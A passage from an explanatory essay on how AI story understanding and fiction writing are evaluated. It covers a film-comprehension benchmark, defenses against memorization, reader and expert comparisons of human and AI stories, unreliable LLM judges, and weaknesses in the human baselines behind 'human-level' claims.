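| Transcript of the dialogue | 48.1% |
| Written descriptions of short clips with sound | 58.9% |
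| Full film with sound | 61.1% |

Dialogue alone was more useful than still pictures alone, and the full film was better than either. The difference between the last two rows is within the margin of error. GPT-5-mini reached 48.1% and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 45.9%, both using the clip descriptions that Gemini 3 Flash wrote. Among the open models, Qwen3-VL-8B scored at most 32.8% and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking at most 27.7%. Four models designed for long videos (HourLLaVA, VAMBA, VideoChat-Flash and LLaVA-NeXT-Video) scored 23% to 27%, close to chance, on 64 frames per film.

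For the human baseline, members of the research team watched ten films whose questions they had not written. They could go back to the film as often as they liked, and they answered 82.0% of 133 questions correctly. Some of their mistakes came from questions with more than one defensible answer, and others from scenes that were easy to miss.

Bamman and colleagues describe 61.1% as well below human level. That's true of these models, but the real gap is probably smaller than 21 points, because the people almost certainly answered unfiltered questions, including some that models find easy. The ten films they were tested on averaged 13.3 questions, close to the overall average of 12.8 before filtering and well above the 10.3 that remained afterward. If Gemini 3 Flash had answered all 151 discarded questions correctly, its score on the full set would have been about 69%.

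A bigger limitation is that the study used Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 only to filter the questions and did not test them on the films. The results therefore show how well cheaper models could follow a film in 2026, and the strongest models might have done considerably better.

### Other defenses against memory

Filtering removes only the questions that the chosen models already answer. Using new stories, as NoCha does, also protects against models that remember more, but this protection weakens as readers discuss the books online and developers train new models on more recent text. Karpinska and colleagues have promised to keep adding new novels. The original set cost $3,330 to make, and running the commercial models on it cost about another $8,000. New novels are also under copyright, so the team can't share them, and some models refuse to process them.

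Unpublished novels would be safer still, but they are hard to obtain. A new children's story for MCTest cost $4.00, while a publishable novel may take years to write.

Changing the names in a famous novel is much easier. The ∞Bench test uses novels altered this way, but when Karpinska and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from them, it identified the original books and the changes.

Another option is to keep the answers private, as NovelQA and QuALITY do. This prevents a model from memorizing the answer key, but not from remembering the novel. GPT-4 scored 60.9% closed-book on a test with private answers. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Bonomo and colleagues object that outsiders can't analyze errors on NovelQA in detail, and they could repair NarrativeQA only because its makers had released everything. Researchers often get around the restriction on QuALITY by reporting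 scores on the validation set, whose answers are public.

Researchers can also keep the test unchanged and use a memorization probe, a separate check of how well a model knows the source. Bamman and colleagues used two. They showed models short runs of frames from ten points in each film and asked for the title, which Gemini 3 Flash got right 28.4% of the time and the other two commercial models at most 3.3%. They also counted web search results for each film to estimate how often people write about it. Test scores had slightly to moderately negative correlations with both title recognition and search counts. If memory were driving the scores, one would expect positive correlations.

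This is some evidence against memory as the explanation, but the filter could have produced the same pattern. It probably removed more of the easy questions about famous films, leaving those films with harder ones. Running the same analysis on all 779 questions would avoid this problem. Gemini 3 Flash also did better on films where its closed-book score was higher (a correlation of 0.43). Bamman and colleagues attribute this to the model's consistency with itself, though leftover memory could also explain it.

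The easiest way to check whether a model is answering from memory is to run the same questions once more without the long text and report this closed-book score beside the main one. The closed-book score may still underestimate how much the model remembers, because a few pages of a novel can bring back details that the title alone does not. Some answers that seem to come from reading may therefore come from memory.

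## Writing stories: comparisons with human authors

There is no right answer when a model writes a new story, so it can't rely on a memorized one, but researchers also have no answer key for grading it. Most of them therefore ask judges whether the model's stories are better than stories by people. In some of these comparisons the models' stories were rated better, in some the people's were, and in others there was little difference.

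Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, listed six such comparisons:

| Human writers | Judges | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average writers | Average readers | AI ahead |
| Top writers (of poems) | Average readers | AI ahead |
| Writing students | Writing students | About even |
| Average writers | A language model | Even |
| Professional writers | Literary experts | People ahead |
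| Professional writers | Literary experts | People ahead |

Human writers did better than AI only when professionals wrote the stories and experts judged them. Because the writers and judges changed together, we can't tell from the list whether the professionals' stories were better or the experts were harder to please. The study in the second row had ordinary readers judge top writers, but it was about poetry.

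Marco and colleagues argue that differences between readers explain much of the disagreement. They gathered 1,471 stories that 101 people had judged and measured 17 features of each, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. They then trained a program for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer, and checked which features each program relied on. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly non-experts, cared most about readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to how themes and emotions developed. But the experts and non-experts had read different stories, which may account for some of the difference.

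### Prompts, authors and ways of voting

The prompt can decide whether the model wins. Asano and Bastos (2026), in *How Creative is AI writing?*, asked 58 people with backgrounds in creative writing to rank four endings to each of 25 Japanese stories. A person had written the first half of every story. The endings were:

- the author's original ending
- one that ChatGPT wrote with only the first half to go on
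- one that ChatGPT wrote with detailed instructions to write as an experienced novelist would
- one that ChatGPT wrote and the story's author then edited

The edited endings ranked highest for quality, followed by the human author's originals, the endings from detailed instructions and those from the bare prompt. Most of the differences were small, and Asano and Bastos identify only the one between first and last place as statistically significant. A study of just one of the three AI versions could have ranked AI above or below the human author, depending on which version it used. Rankings also varied with the question asked, as the edited endings ranked lowest for originality.

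The choice of human authors can also be misleading. In 2025 the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog, four by AI and four by established authors, including himself. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that 964 people voted. According to Lawrence (2025), the AI stories scored higher on average, and an AI story came first. One of the human authors also took the test, guessed wrong about four stories out of five, and chose two AI stories as the best.

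Lawrence warned that the test was not scientifically rigorous. It's also a poor measure of what these authors are known for, because 350 words give them little chance to show that they can keep a plot going for 500 pages.

Finally, judges can score stories or choose a favorite, and the two methods can produce different winners. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, gave readers at an Italian public library a story by Alberto Moravia and two by ChatGPT, which had instructions to imitate its plot and style. The readers did not know that AI had written any of them. Eighteen people scored all three from 0 to 10:

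| Story | Average score | Times ranked first, including ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moravia | 6.83 | 6 |
| First imitation | 7.33 | 9 |
| Second imitation | 7.42 | 7 |

The second imitation had the highest average score, but more people liked the first one best. With so few readers, each average has a margin of error of about a point, so none of the three was a clear winner. ChatGPT also had the advantage of starting from Moravia's plot.

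### True and false labels

Readers may respond to what they believe about the author as well as to the story. Sydney Sears and Deena Weisberg of Villanova University measured the two effects separately in *Bot or not*, published in a psychology journal in 2026. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. The researchers told some readers that the author was a person and others that it was an AI, sometimes falsely.

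Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that readers rated AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% more engaging than human ones. Ratings were another 3% higher when readers believed a person had written the story. If this belief has the same effect on both kinds of story, the AI stories' lead in quality would be about 3% with accurate labels and about 9% with the labels reversed.

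In two further tests, about 900 people guessed who had written the stories. They were right 39% of the time in one test and 52% in the other, where random guessing would score 50%. The 39% score suggests that readers had a wrong idea of what AI writing looks like. In The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), Weisberg says that people underestimate AI because they assume creative writing requires emotional understanding and lived experience. In an earlier version of the paper, people who said they knew a lot about AI guessed better, but those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not.

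The main experiment's weakness is that it used only six stories, three by ChatGPT and three by human authors. Even if ChatGPT and human authors write equally well on average, individual stories vary, so the two sets will differ somewhat in quality, and the AI set will be better half the time. With 1,682 readers, even a small difference will show up clearly. The experiment is therefore good evidence about these six stories and the effect of the labels, but much weaker evidence about AI fiction in general. Appel, Malecki and colleagues used a better design for studying AI fiction in general, in which each participant read one of 100 human stories or one of 100 AI stories.

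Other research supports the finding about labels. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing* describes sixteen experiments, with 27,491 participants, on how people react when they learn that a machine wrote a text. University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) reports that people judged AI-assisted writing less authentic and enjoyable even when the text was identical. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* describes a study that swapped the labels on human and ChatGPT stories and found that readers disliked stories they believed were by AI.

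Hiding the author is therefore the right way to compare the stories themselves. It doesn't show whether people want to read AI fiction, since book buyers usually care who the author is. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) notes that authors have lost publishing deals after accusations that they used AI.

### Experts and ordinary readers on the same pages

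To find out how much the judges matter, researchers need to show the same texts to experts and ordinary readers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, did this with imitations of 50 acclaimed authors, including Virginia Woolf and Kazuo Ishiguro. The imitations were written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 28 human writers, nearly all of them from graduate creative writing programs. The human writers earned $75 per passage and had no time limit.

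Writers and models received the same prompt, which contained 20 excerpts from an author's work, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of a real passage by that author. They had to write a passage of 200 to 450 words with the same content in the author's style.

In a second round, Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and then trained the model to turn each description back into the author's text. They left out the passage the model would later have to imitate.

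The 28 writers served as expert judges but never judged their own work. Another 131 people, all college-educated, served as lay judges. Three experts and five lay judges compared each pair of passages without knowing who had written them, and the majority in each group decided. The figures show how often each group preferred the human passage:

| Judges | Model's method | Better writing | Closer to the author's style |
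| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | Prompt only | 82.7% | 72.0% |
| Experts | Fine-tuned | 37.8% | 18.9% |
| Lay judges | Prompt only | 44.0% | 52.7% |
| Lay judges | Fine-tuned | 31.1% | 20.0% |

With prompting alone, the result depended entirely on which group judged the writing. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the model's writing, and the share of pairs in which experts chose the human writing fell from 82.7% to 37.8%. The second round had fewer authors and only one model, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

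In the first round, lay judges chose the model's writing in 56% of 150 pairs, a result that could easily be due to chance. The claim in the paper's abstract that they consistently preferred AI writing is therefore a little too strong for that round. Lay judges also agreed with each other much less than the experts did, with chance-corrected agreement on writing quality of 0.07 to 0.22, compared with 0.41 to 0.67 for the experts.

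Lay judges often explained their choices by saying that a passage flowed well or was easier to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for them. Experts wrote more about the narrator's point of view and how particular images or phrases worked. But one expert, after learning that they had preferred AI passages, worried that they had looked mainly for readability.

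In this study, fine-tuned GPT-4o beat early-career writers at imitating authors like Ishiguro. It was not compared with Ishiguro himself, because judges might have recognized the original passages or found them online. The prompt supplied the events, so neither the model nor the writers had to invent a plot. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that such short passages may not reflect plot, structure or character development.

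### Checklists and LLM judges

Breaking the evaluation of a story into smaller questions can make it less a matter of taste. An earlier study by Chakrabarty and others, *Art or Artifice?* (2023), introduced the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, a set of 14 yes-or-no questions named after a psychological test of creativity. *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) reprints several of them, including whether the ending feels "natural and earned" and whether the story is free of clichés.

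Ten experts applied the tests to 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and 36 by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Three experts judged each story, for a total of 2,016 answers. The *New Yorker* stories passed far more of the tests than the models' stories. The study compared 2023 models with some of the most selectively published fiction in print, so it doesn't show how the models compared with ordinary writers.

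The experts' overall scores agreed fairly well (0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement), but there was still a good deal of disagreement. Similar overall scores can also hide disagreement on individual questions. In the extreme case, two experts could both give a story 7 out of 14, with one passing it only on the first seven questions and the other only on the last seven.

Expert readers are expensive, so many researchers now use LLM judges. The judge receives a story and a description of the qualities to look for, often with a few graded examples, and returns a score. To check the judge, researchers compare its scores with human ratings of an existing set of stories. A judge that passes this check can still score new stories inaccurately.

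*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a clear case. The judge was a group of Llama and Qwen models that rated stories from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including empathy and engagement. Its scores had a correlation of 0.646 with human ratings on the collection that the researchers used to choose it. They then gave it 60 new pairs of stories, each with one story by a reasoning model and one by an older or simpler model. Seven students of English and psychology read the same pairs and chose the story they preferred:

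| Reasoning model and its opponent | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge preferred it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (automatic effort) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 20 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 19 of 20 |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 59 of 60 |

The last row makes the gap look larger than it is. The judge averaged its five scores for each story, and the story with the higher average won, however small the difference. A slight but consistent preference for one style could therefore make that style win nearly every pair. The readers' figure counts individual votes, and readers agreed with each other barely more often than chance. The DeepSeek pairs are better evidence against the judge, because the judge strongly favored the model that readers liked slightly less.

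The LLM judge's scores may have reflected style more than psychological depth. It gave much higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences (a correlation of −0.70 between sentence length and score), and the reasoning models wrote shorter sentences. All five versions of the judge that the researchers tried favored the reasoning models, so LLM judges need to be checked against people even when they agree with each other.

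Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared people's ratings with an LLM judge's on 100 human stories from an online writing forum and 100 stories by five models. Neither the people nor the judge knew who had written them. These are the average scores, out of 5, on seven of the 11 dimensions:

| Dimension | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
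| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People saw little difference between the two groups. Only authenticity and elaboration differed significantly, and with 11 dimensions tested, the authenticity difference could easily be due to chance. The judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11. On six dimensions, including creativity, it gave every AI story a perfect score, so those scores could not distinguish the best AI stories from the worst.

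The judge was also a poor guide to which human stories people liked. Its rankings matched theirs best on elaboration, with a correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.01 on surprise. Tutone and colleagues found that the judge's creativity scores were most closely related to its scores for elaboration, while people's were more closely related to novelty, originality and surprise. If a developer used this judge to compare its model with human authors, the model would seem ahead on every measure.

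### The shape of the plot

Researchers can also compare plots directly. Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, collected 819 Wikipedia synopses of lesser-known films. They changed the names, gave GPT-4 each film's title, genre and opening situation, and had it write a synopsis of its own. Trained annotators then labeled 440 of the synopses by story arc, which traces the main character's fortunes from beginning to end:

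| Story arc | How fortunes change | Human synopses | GPT-4 synopses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Man in a Hole | Fall, then rise | 30.7% | 51.3% |
| Double Man in a Hole | Fall and rise, twice | 21.0% | 12.6% |
| Cinderella | Rise, fall, rise | 15.1% | 17.2% |
| Riches to Rags | Gradual fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Oedipus | Fall, rise, fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Icarus | Rise, then fall | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Rags to Riches | Gradual rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |

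About 29% of the human synopses had arcs that end badly, compared with 6% of GPT-4's. GPT-4's plots were also more alike. Based on the share of synopses with each arc, two random GPT-4 synopses would have the same arc about 33% of the time, and two human ones about 20% of the time.

The annotators also marked five turning points in each synopsis. GPT-4 placed the first three about where human writers did, but it placed the last two, the major setback and the climax, earlier. Tian and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often introduced these two events briefly and resolved them quickly.

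Tian and colleagues measured emotion by having GPT-4 choose three adjectives for the main character's feelings in each sentence, then looking up how intense and how positive those words were in a published list. The human synopses were more intense and less positive than GPT-4's, and both gaps widened in the second half. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training to be helpful made it avoid unhappy endings.

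The researchers suspected that GPT-4 wrote weaker plots because it understood plots less well. When asked to find the turning points in a synopsis, it matched the annotators' answers 25.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% for people. Its stories were more suspenseful when it first marked the last three turning points in its outline. Judges ranked these stories the most suspenseful of three versions 48.3% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those written from a plain outline. When asked for a particular story arc, however, GPT-4 produced the right one only 54% of the time.

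These results are dated, since the GPT-4 version is from June 2023. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the human synopses summarized finished films while GPT-4 had only a premise to work from.

### The same story many times

Newer models write much longer stories, but their plots still share patterns. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) took 10,272 short stories from published books and used a model to infer a prompt that could have led to each. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote stories from those prompts. Together with the originals, these made 61,608 stories, averaging 4,753 words.

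Another model answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often it jumps in time and whether the narrator comments on its themes. Russell and colleagues set aside the questions about style and trained a classifier on the other answers. The classifier distinguished human from AI stories with an F1 score of 93.2%. The AI stories tended to explain their themes and follow a single tidy plot. The human stories had more flashbacks, and their main characters' choices were more often morally ambiguous.

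A classifier can distinguish AI stories from human ones without showing which are better, and some readers may prefer a tidy plot. More importantly, the five models' stories resembled one another more than the human stories did. On a 0-to-1 scale of how unusual a story's combination of features was, human stories averaged 0.71 and AI stories 0.49. However, there were five AI stories for every human one, which may have made the human choices look rarer.

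The prompts may have added to the similarity, because the five models all worked from the same prompt, which the human author had never seen. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) addresses this by identifying which features are connected to what each prompt asks for. It also compares StoryScope's automatic answers with a person's coding of the stories, and cautions that StoryScope's questions about perspective don't fully capture what literary theorists mean by voice.

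*Echoes in AI* (2025) measures repetition more directly. It gives a story a higher score when the story's plot elements rarely appear in many other continuations written by a model. Human stories scored higher than AI stories, partly because of the method, since a model is likely to repeat its own plot elements. But some events in Llama 3's stories also appeared in GPT-4's continuations. Changing the instructions hardly affected the scores.

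Most reader comparisons can't detect this kind of repetition. In the Villanova experiment, each person read one story, so the ratings would have been the same even if ChatGPT had written a thousand more with nearly the same plot. A reader who likes the first of these stories may be less impressed by the tenth.

### Can a story please without a plan?

A model can write an enjoyable story without keeping track of much. Clear prose helps, as the lay judges' comments show, and writing a few hundred clear words requires little planning. A familiar plot also helps, because the model can follow a pattern that appears thousands of times in its training data and readers will fill in much of the reasoning. If the narrator states the theme, the events don't have to convey it. Farrell's readers often praised the two imitations as fluid and moving, though some found them clichéd, predictable or preachy.

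A model can also draw on an author's work in its training data. In the fine-tuning experiment, GPT-4o was trained on the authors' complete works, and it may already have memorized parts of some of them. Its versions shared little wording with the target passages, so it did not simply copy them. But the author had already decided what would happen, and the prompt included that plan.

The best reply is that these methods stop working as a story gets longer. Suppose the story about Nadia and her dog continues for another 5,000 words. Nadia can't use the leash the next morning if the boy in the park keeps it, and her sister can't ask how she found the dog if Nadia never tells her that he escaped. Every scene adds such facts, and a writer who loses track of them will soon contradict one. Automatic checks have found few contradictions in GPT-5's stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. It's hard to see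 how a model could stay this consistent without keeping track of characters and causes in some form.

This seems right for long stories, though it doesn't show how much the model has to track. A single plot told in order gives the model less to track than one with flashbacks, secrets and several characters who know different things. If models tend to write simple plots, they can stay consistent more easily. A harder test would require a complicated plot and check whether each character acts only on what that character could know.

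A program can also plan stories better than it writes them. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) describes TALE-SPIN, a 1977 program that drew on Schank and Abelson's work. Its characters made plans to achieve goals such as satisfying their hunger, so their actions had explicit reasons, but few readers would choose its stories over ChatGPT's. The survey recommends measuring separate qualities of a story instead of looking for one benchmark of "narrative quality". For example, researchers could score consistency and the handling of characters' motives separately from how much readers enjoy the prose.

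## How a score becomes a claim of human-level competence

Researchers can count a model's right answers. To call its story understanding "human-level", they have to draw a further conclusion from that count, usually by comparing it with a score for people. Suppose a model scores 90% on a test of story endings, and the published human figure is 88%. Anyone who concludes that the model understands stories as people do has accepted all of these statements:

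| Statement | What it assumes |
| --- | --- |
| The model would score about 90% on new items of the same kind. | It had not seen the items before, and there were enough of them. |
| It does this task as well as people. | The human figure comes from a relevant group who answered the same items under similar conditions. |
| It can tell how a simple story should end as well as people can. | No shortcut gives the endings away. |
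| It understands stories as people do. | Skill at choosing endings comes with the rest of story understanding, in models as in people. |

The last assumption is often reasonable for people, since a child who can pick the sensible ending can usually also say what the characters wanted. But a version of BERT fine-tuned to choose endings can't answer any other question about the story.

The assumption that the items are new to the model is hard to check. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried to check it for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They had GPT-4o reword 100 questions to describe their topics indirectly instead of naming them. They took the resulting drop in six models' average accuracy, from 61.5% to 54.5%, as a sign of memorization. But the new wording may also have made the questions harder. GPT-4o, which wrote it,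 was the only one of the six that did no worse.

### Who the people were

The human score used for comparison can be just as doubtful. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines the human scores behind claims of "superhuman" language understanding. Many of its examples come from SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tests that includes COPA. The best systems scored higher than people on six of the ten, and people ranked eighth overall.

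The human scores came from quite different procedures. Here are five of them, with the highest score among the top five systems:

| Test | Source of the human score | Hourly pay | People | Best system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COPA (causes and effects) | Majority of five workers on 100 items | $23.75 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | Majority of five workers on 100 items | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
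| ReCoRD (reading with common sense) | 2,257 online workers | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| MultiRC (questions that need several sentences) | Majority of four native speakers on 166 items | Not stated | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| WiC (meanings of a word in context) | Average of individual scores on sets of 100 items | Not stated | 80.0 | 77.7 |

On most of these tests, people answered only a sample of the items, while the systems answered all of them. The BoolQ sample was 3% of the test. With 100 items, a score of 89% has a margin of error of about six points, so the best system's lead of 3.4 points could be due to chance. People's perfect score on COPA is also imprecise, because workers whose true accuracy was 97% would get all 100 items right about 5% of the time.

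Majority voting also raises the human score. If each worker chooses correctly between two options 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three workers will be right 93.9% of the time, and the majority of five 97.3%. In practice the gain is smaller, because people tend to make mistakes on the same hard items. The human score of 94% on Cosmos QA came from majority votes of three workers, so a typical worker probably scored between 85% and 94%.

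The workers who took COPA and BoolQ were also selected. They first practiced on sample items, and only those who did at least as well as the median worker went on to the real ones. The human scores therefore reflect the combined answers of five of the better workers, which are harder to match than the answers of one average person.

Other choices probably lowered the human scores. Declerck and colleagues suggest that paying workers $3.60 an hour may explain part of the gap on ReCoRD, since people paid that rate have little reason to take care. Pay can't fully explain the systems' leads, because the BoolQ workers earned over six times as much and still scored lower than the best system.

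The human score also depends on how much time workers get and how their answers are scored. For SQuAD, a test on factual articles, workers were advised to spend two minutes on five questions, or 24 seconds on each. One worker's answer was then scored against the answers of others, so a worker could lose credit for marking a slightly longer phrase. For the second version, workers had a minute per question and the majority answer was scored. The best system led people by 8.3 points on the first version and by 4.1 on the second. The second version also added questions with no answer, so the extra time and majority scoring may account for only part of the change.

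Finally, the answer key can be wrong. In one SuperGLUE item, a passage describes shower gel as an "effective and perfectly acceptable substitute" for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is yes. A careful reader will answer no and be marked wrong, but a system trained on thousands of items from the same source may give the official answer if the key's mistakes follow a pattern.

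These faults make the rankings unreliable in both directions. A better human baseline might have put people ahead of the 2023 systems on BoolQ, or further behind them.

Test makers also have to decide which people a model should match. Declerck and colleagues point out that IBM's Deep Blue played the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Language researchers more often use whoever is available and call the result "human performance". For a claim about ordinary readers, the best baseline is probably ordinary readers who are paid decently, given enough time and scored separately. A researcher might reasonably add professional editors for finding plot holes, or for judging fiction, where experts and lay readers can reach opposite verdicts. A model could be better than most readers but worse than most editors, which a single "human level" would not show.

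### The perfect score on the Story Cloze Test

The human score on the Story Cloze Test is 100% because Mostafazadeh and colleagues kept only items on which all six checkers agreed. Their 2016 paper describes no separate trial in which people chose between the two endings.

To see how strong this effect can be, suppose workers have written 1,000 items, of which 500 are clear and 500 are debatable. Any reader judges the endings as intended 98% of the time on the clear items and 70% of the time on the debatable ones. A typical reader would score 84% on the full set.

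Now six checkers look at each item, and the test makers keep it only if all six agree with the key:

| Items | Chance that all six agree | Items kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 0.98⁶ = 88.6% | 443 |
| Debatable | 0.70⁶ = 11.8% | 59 |

A new reader with the same ability would score about 95% on the 502 remaining items, and the checkers would score 100%. Only 28% of the items remained in the real test, so the filter may have been even more selective.

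It is reasonable to remove items on which sensible readers disagree, because they are a poor test of a machine, and a model that fails on the obvious items that remain has a real weakness. But the resulting 100% human score does not measure how well people predict endings. A model that scores 95% may have missed items that nearly everyone finds easy, or it may have done as well as a new reader would. Researchers could find out which by giving the finished items to people who had no part in checking them.

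Adversarial filtering, used to build ART, can add to this effect. If test makers drop both the items that people find hard and those that a model finds easy, the gap between people and machines will be large even if the two scored similarly on the original items.

### What 133 questions can show

Human samples are usually small because people are expensive and slow. The human score of 82.0% on the Hollywood film benchmark, for instance, comes from 133 questions. The standard error of a percentage *p* measured on *n* questions is

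√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.82 × 0.18 / 133) = 0.033

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 6.5 points, in each direction, so the people's true accuracy on questions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 75.5% to 88.5%.

The best model's 61.1% on 628 questions has a smaller standard error, 0.019. To compare the two scores, one combines the errors:

√(0.033² + 0.019²) = 0.038

Multiplying the standard error of the difference by 1.96 gives 7.5 points, so any smaller difference between the model and the people could easily be due to chance. A real difference of 7.5 points would reach that threshold only about half the time. The real difference would have to be 10 or 11 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

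The reported gap of 21 points is well beyond this. But the people almost certainly answered the unfiltered questions, on which the model would have scored up to about 69%. At that score, the gap would be 13 points, with an interval from about 6 to 21. The people were probably still ahead, but it's unclear by how much.

If a model scored 80%, a headline writer could call it "human-level" without contradicting the data, but the data would also fit a model several points worse than people. To have the same 80% chance of detecting a gap between 82% and 85%, the model and the human group would each need to answer about 2,400 questions. At 13 questions per film, the people would have to watch around 180 films. Giving both the same questions would help, because researchers could then compare their answers item by item.

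The uncertainty is also larger than the formula gives, because the 133 questions cover only ten films and a viewer who was tired during one film could miss several questions about it. When Bamman and colleagues explain how they measured the result, they call it "expert-level human performance" because the viewers were members of their own team, but in the abstract they write only "human-level". Someone who watched each film once, without going back to check, would probably score lower.

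### Matching the conditions

In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued for "species-fair" comparisons. He borrowed a distinction from cognitive science between competence (what someone knows or can do) and performance (what they show in a particular test). A person who knows the answer may still fail because of poor eyesight or a confusing instruction, and a machine may fail for equally superficial reasons.

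In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, Andrew Lampinen re-examined earlier research that had found people were better than models at sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. The people had received instructions and training, while the models were tested without such preparation. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with examples, they did better than the people had. His reanalysis of the human data also suggested that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first. The study concerned grammar, but people and models can easily be given unequal preparation in a test of stories too.

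Matching how people and models prepare for a test can also help the people. The record-setting systems on SuperGLUE were fine-tuned on labeled examples of each task, while most of the human workers practiced on about 30 examples. Without such fine-tuning, ChatGPT scored 58.0 on COPA in early 2023, barely above chance, compared with 99.4 for the best fine-tuned system. Some of that gap came from differences between the models, but preparation for the test probably explains much of it.

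Access to the text matters most with long works. A model that receives a whole novel can look up any sentence while it answers, whereas a person who finished the book last month must rely on memory. Letting that person search the book would be fairer if the claim is about understanding, but a closed book would be fairer if the claim is about what readers retain. With films, the person can have the advantage, because someone who can watch and rewind the film has far more information than a model given 256 silent stills.

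People and language models can't be matched completely, because a model has read more than any person and hasn't grown up in a family. The argument is also easy to misuse, since someone can blame almost any failure on the conditions. The best way to prevent this is to name the condition that supposedly caused the failure, change it, and rerun the test, as Lampinen did.

### The comprehension challenge

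Even a fair comparison on story endings would measure only how well programs and people handle story endings. In *Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool*, Paritosh and Marcus (2016) wanted a test that covers everything people would expect each other to learn or infer from a story. Their example was a spy thriller too new to have a study guide. A program should be able to say who leaked the secrets, why the hero flew to Moscow and how the story makes a reader feel.

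They thought exams written for people would be a poor substitute. Exam writers choose questions that separate strong readers from weak ones, so they leave out questions that nearly everyone can answer, which may be the ones a machine gets wrong.

To find the full range of questions, Paritosh and Marcus proposed a game for three people who can't otherwise communicate. The reader and the judge have the story. The guesser doesn't, but pretends to. Each round works as follows:

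1. The game randomly picks the reader or the guesser to ask a question about the story.
2. Both of them answer it.
3. The judge sees the two answers without names and tries to identify the reader's.
4. The judge gets a point for being right, and whichever player the judge picked also gets a point.
5. The question and answers go up on a shared whiteboard, where the guesser can learn from them.

Their example is the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn." Asked what is for sale, the guesser says jewelry, which shows that they are guessing. But the whiteboard now shows that the answer is shoes, so the reader has to think of a new question, such as when somebody wore them.

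With the story about Nadia, for example, a guesser who had learned that she was looking for her dog could probably work out what she took off the hook, so the reader would do better to ask what the boy in the park was eating. The guesser is in effect a human partial-input control, and the reader has a reason to avoid any question the guesser can answer.

The game stops when new questions no longer help the judge tell the two players apart. Paritosh and Marcus reasoned that the whiteboard must then hold enough information for someone to understand the story about as well as if they had read it. They proposed running the game many times and merging the questions into the test.

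Not showing guessers the story should remove many questions that can be answered from general knowledge alone. The stopping rule is less convincing, because a game may end when the reader runs out of ideas, and for a novel the whiteboard could grow very long before a guesser knew as much as a reader. The scoring could also reward trivia, since a question about the boy's sandwich identifies the reader very well but has little to do with the plot. Paritosh and Marcus presented the method as a starting point that still needed testing.

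Their proposal also makes the human standard explicit. The players come from a chosen population, such as second graders or doctors, and the resulting test measures comprehension relative to that group. A model might then pass the test based on second graders but fail the one based on doctors, even though both tests cover the same story.

### The Marcus and Brundage bet

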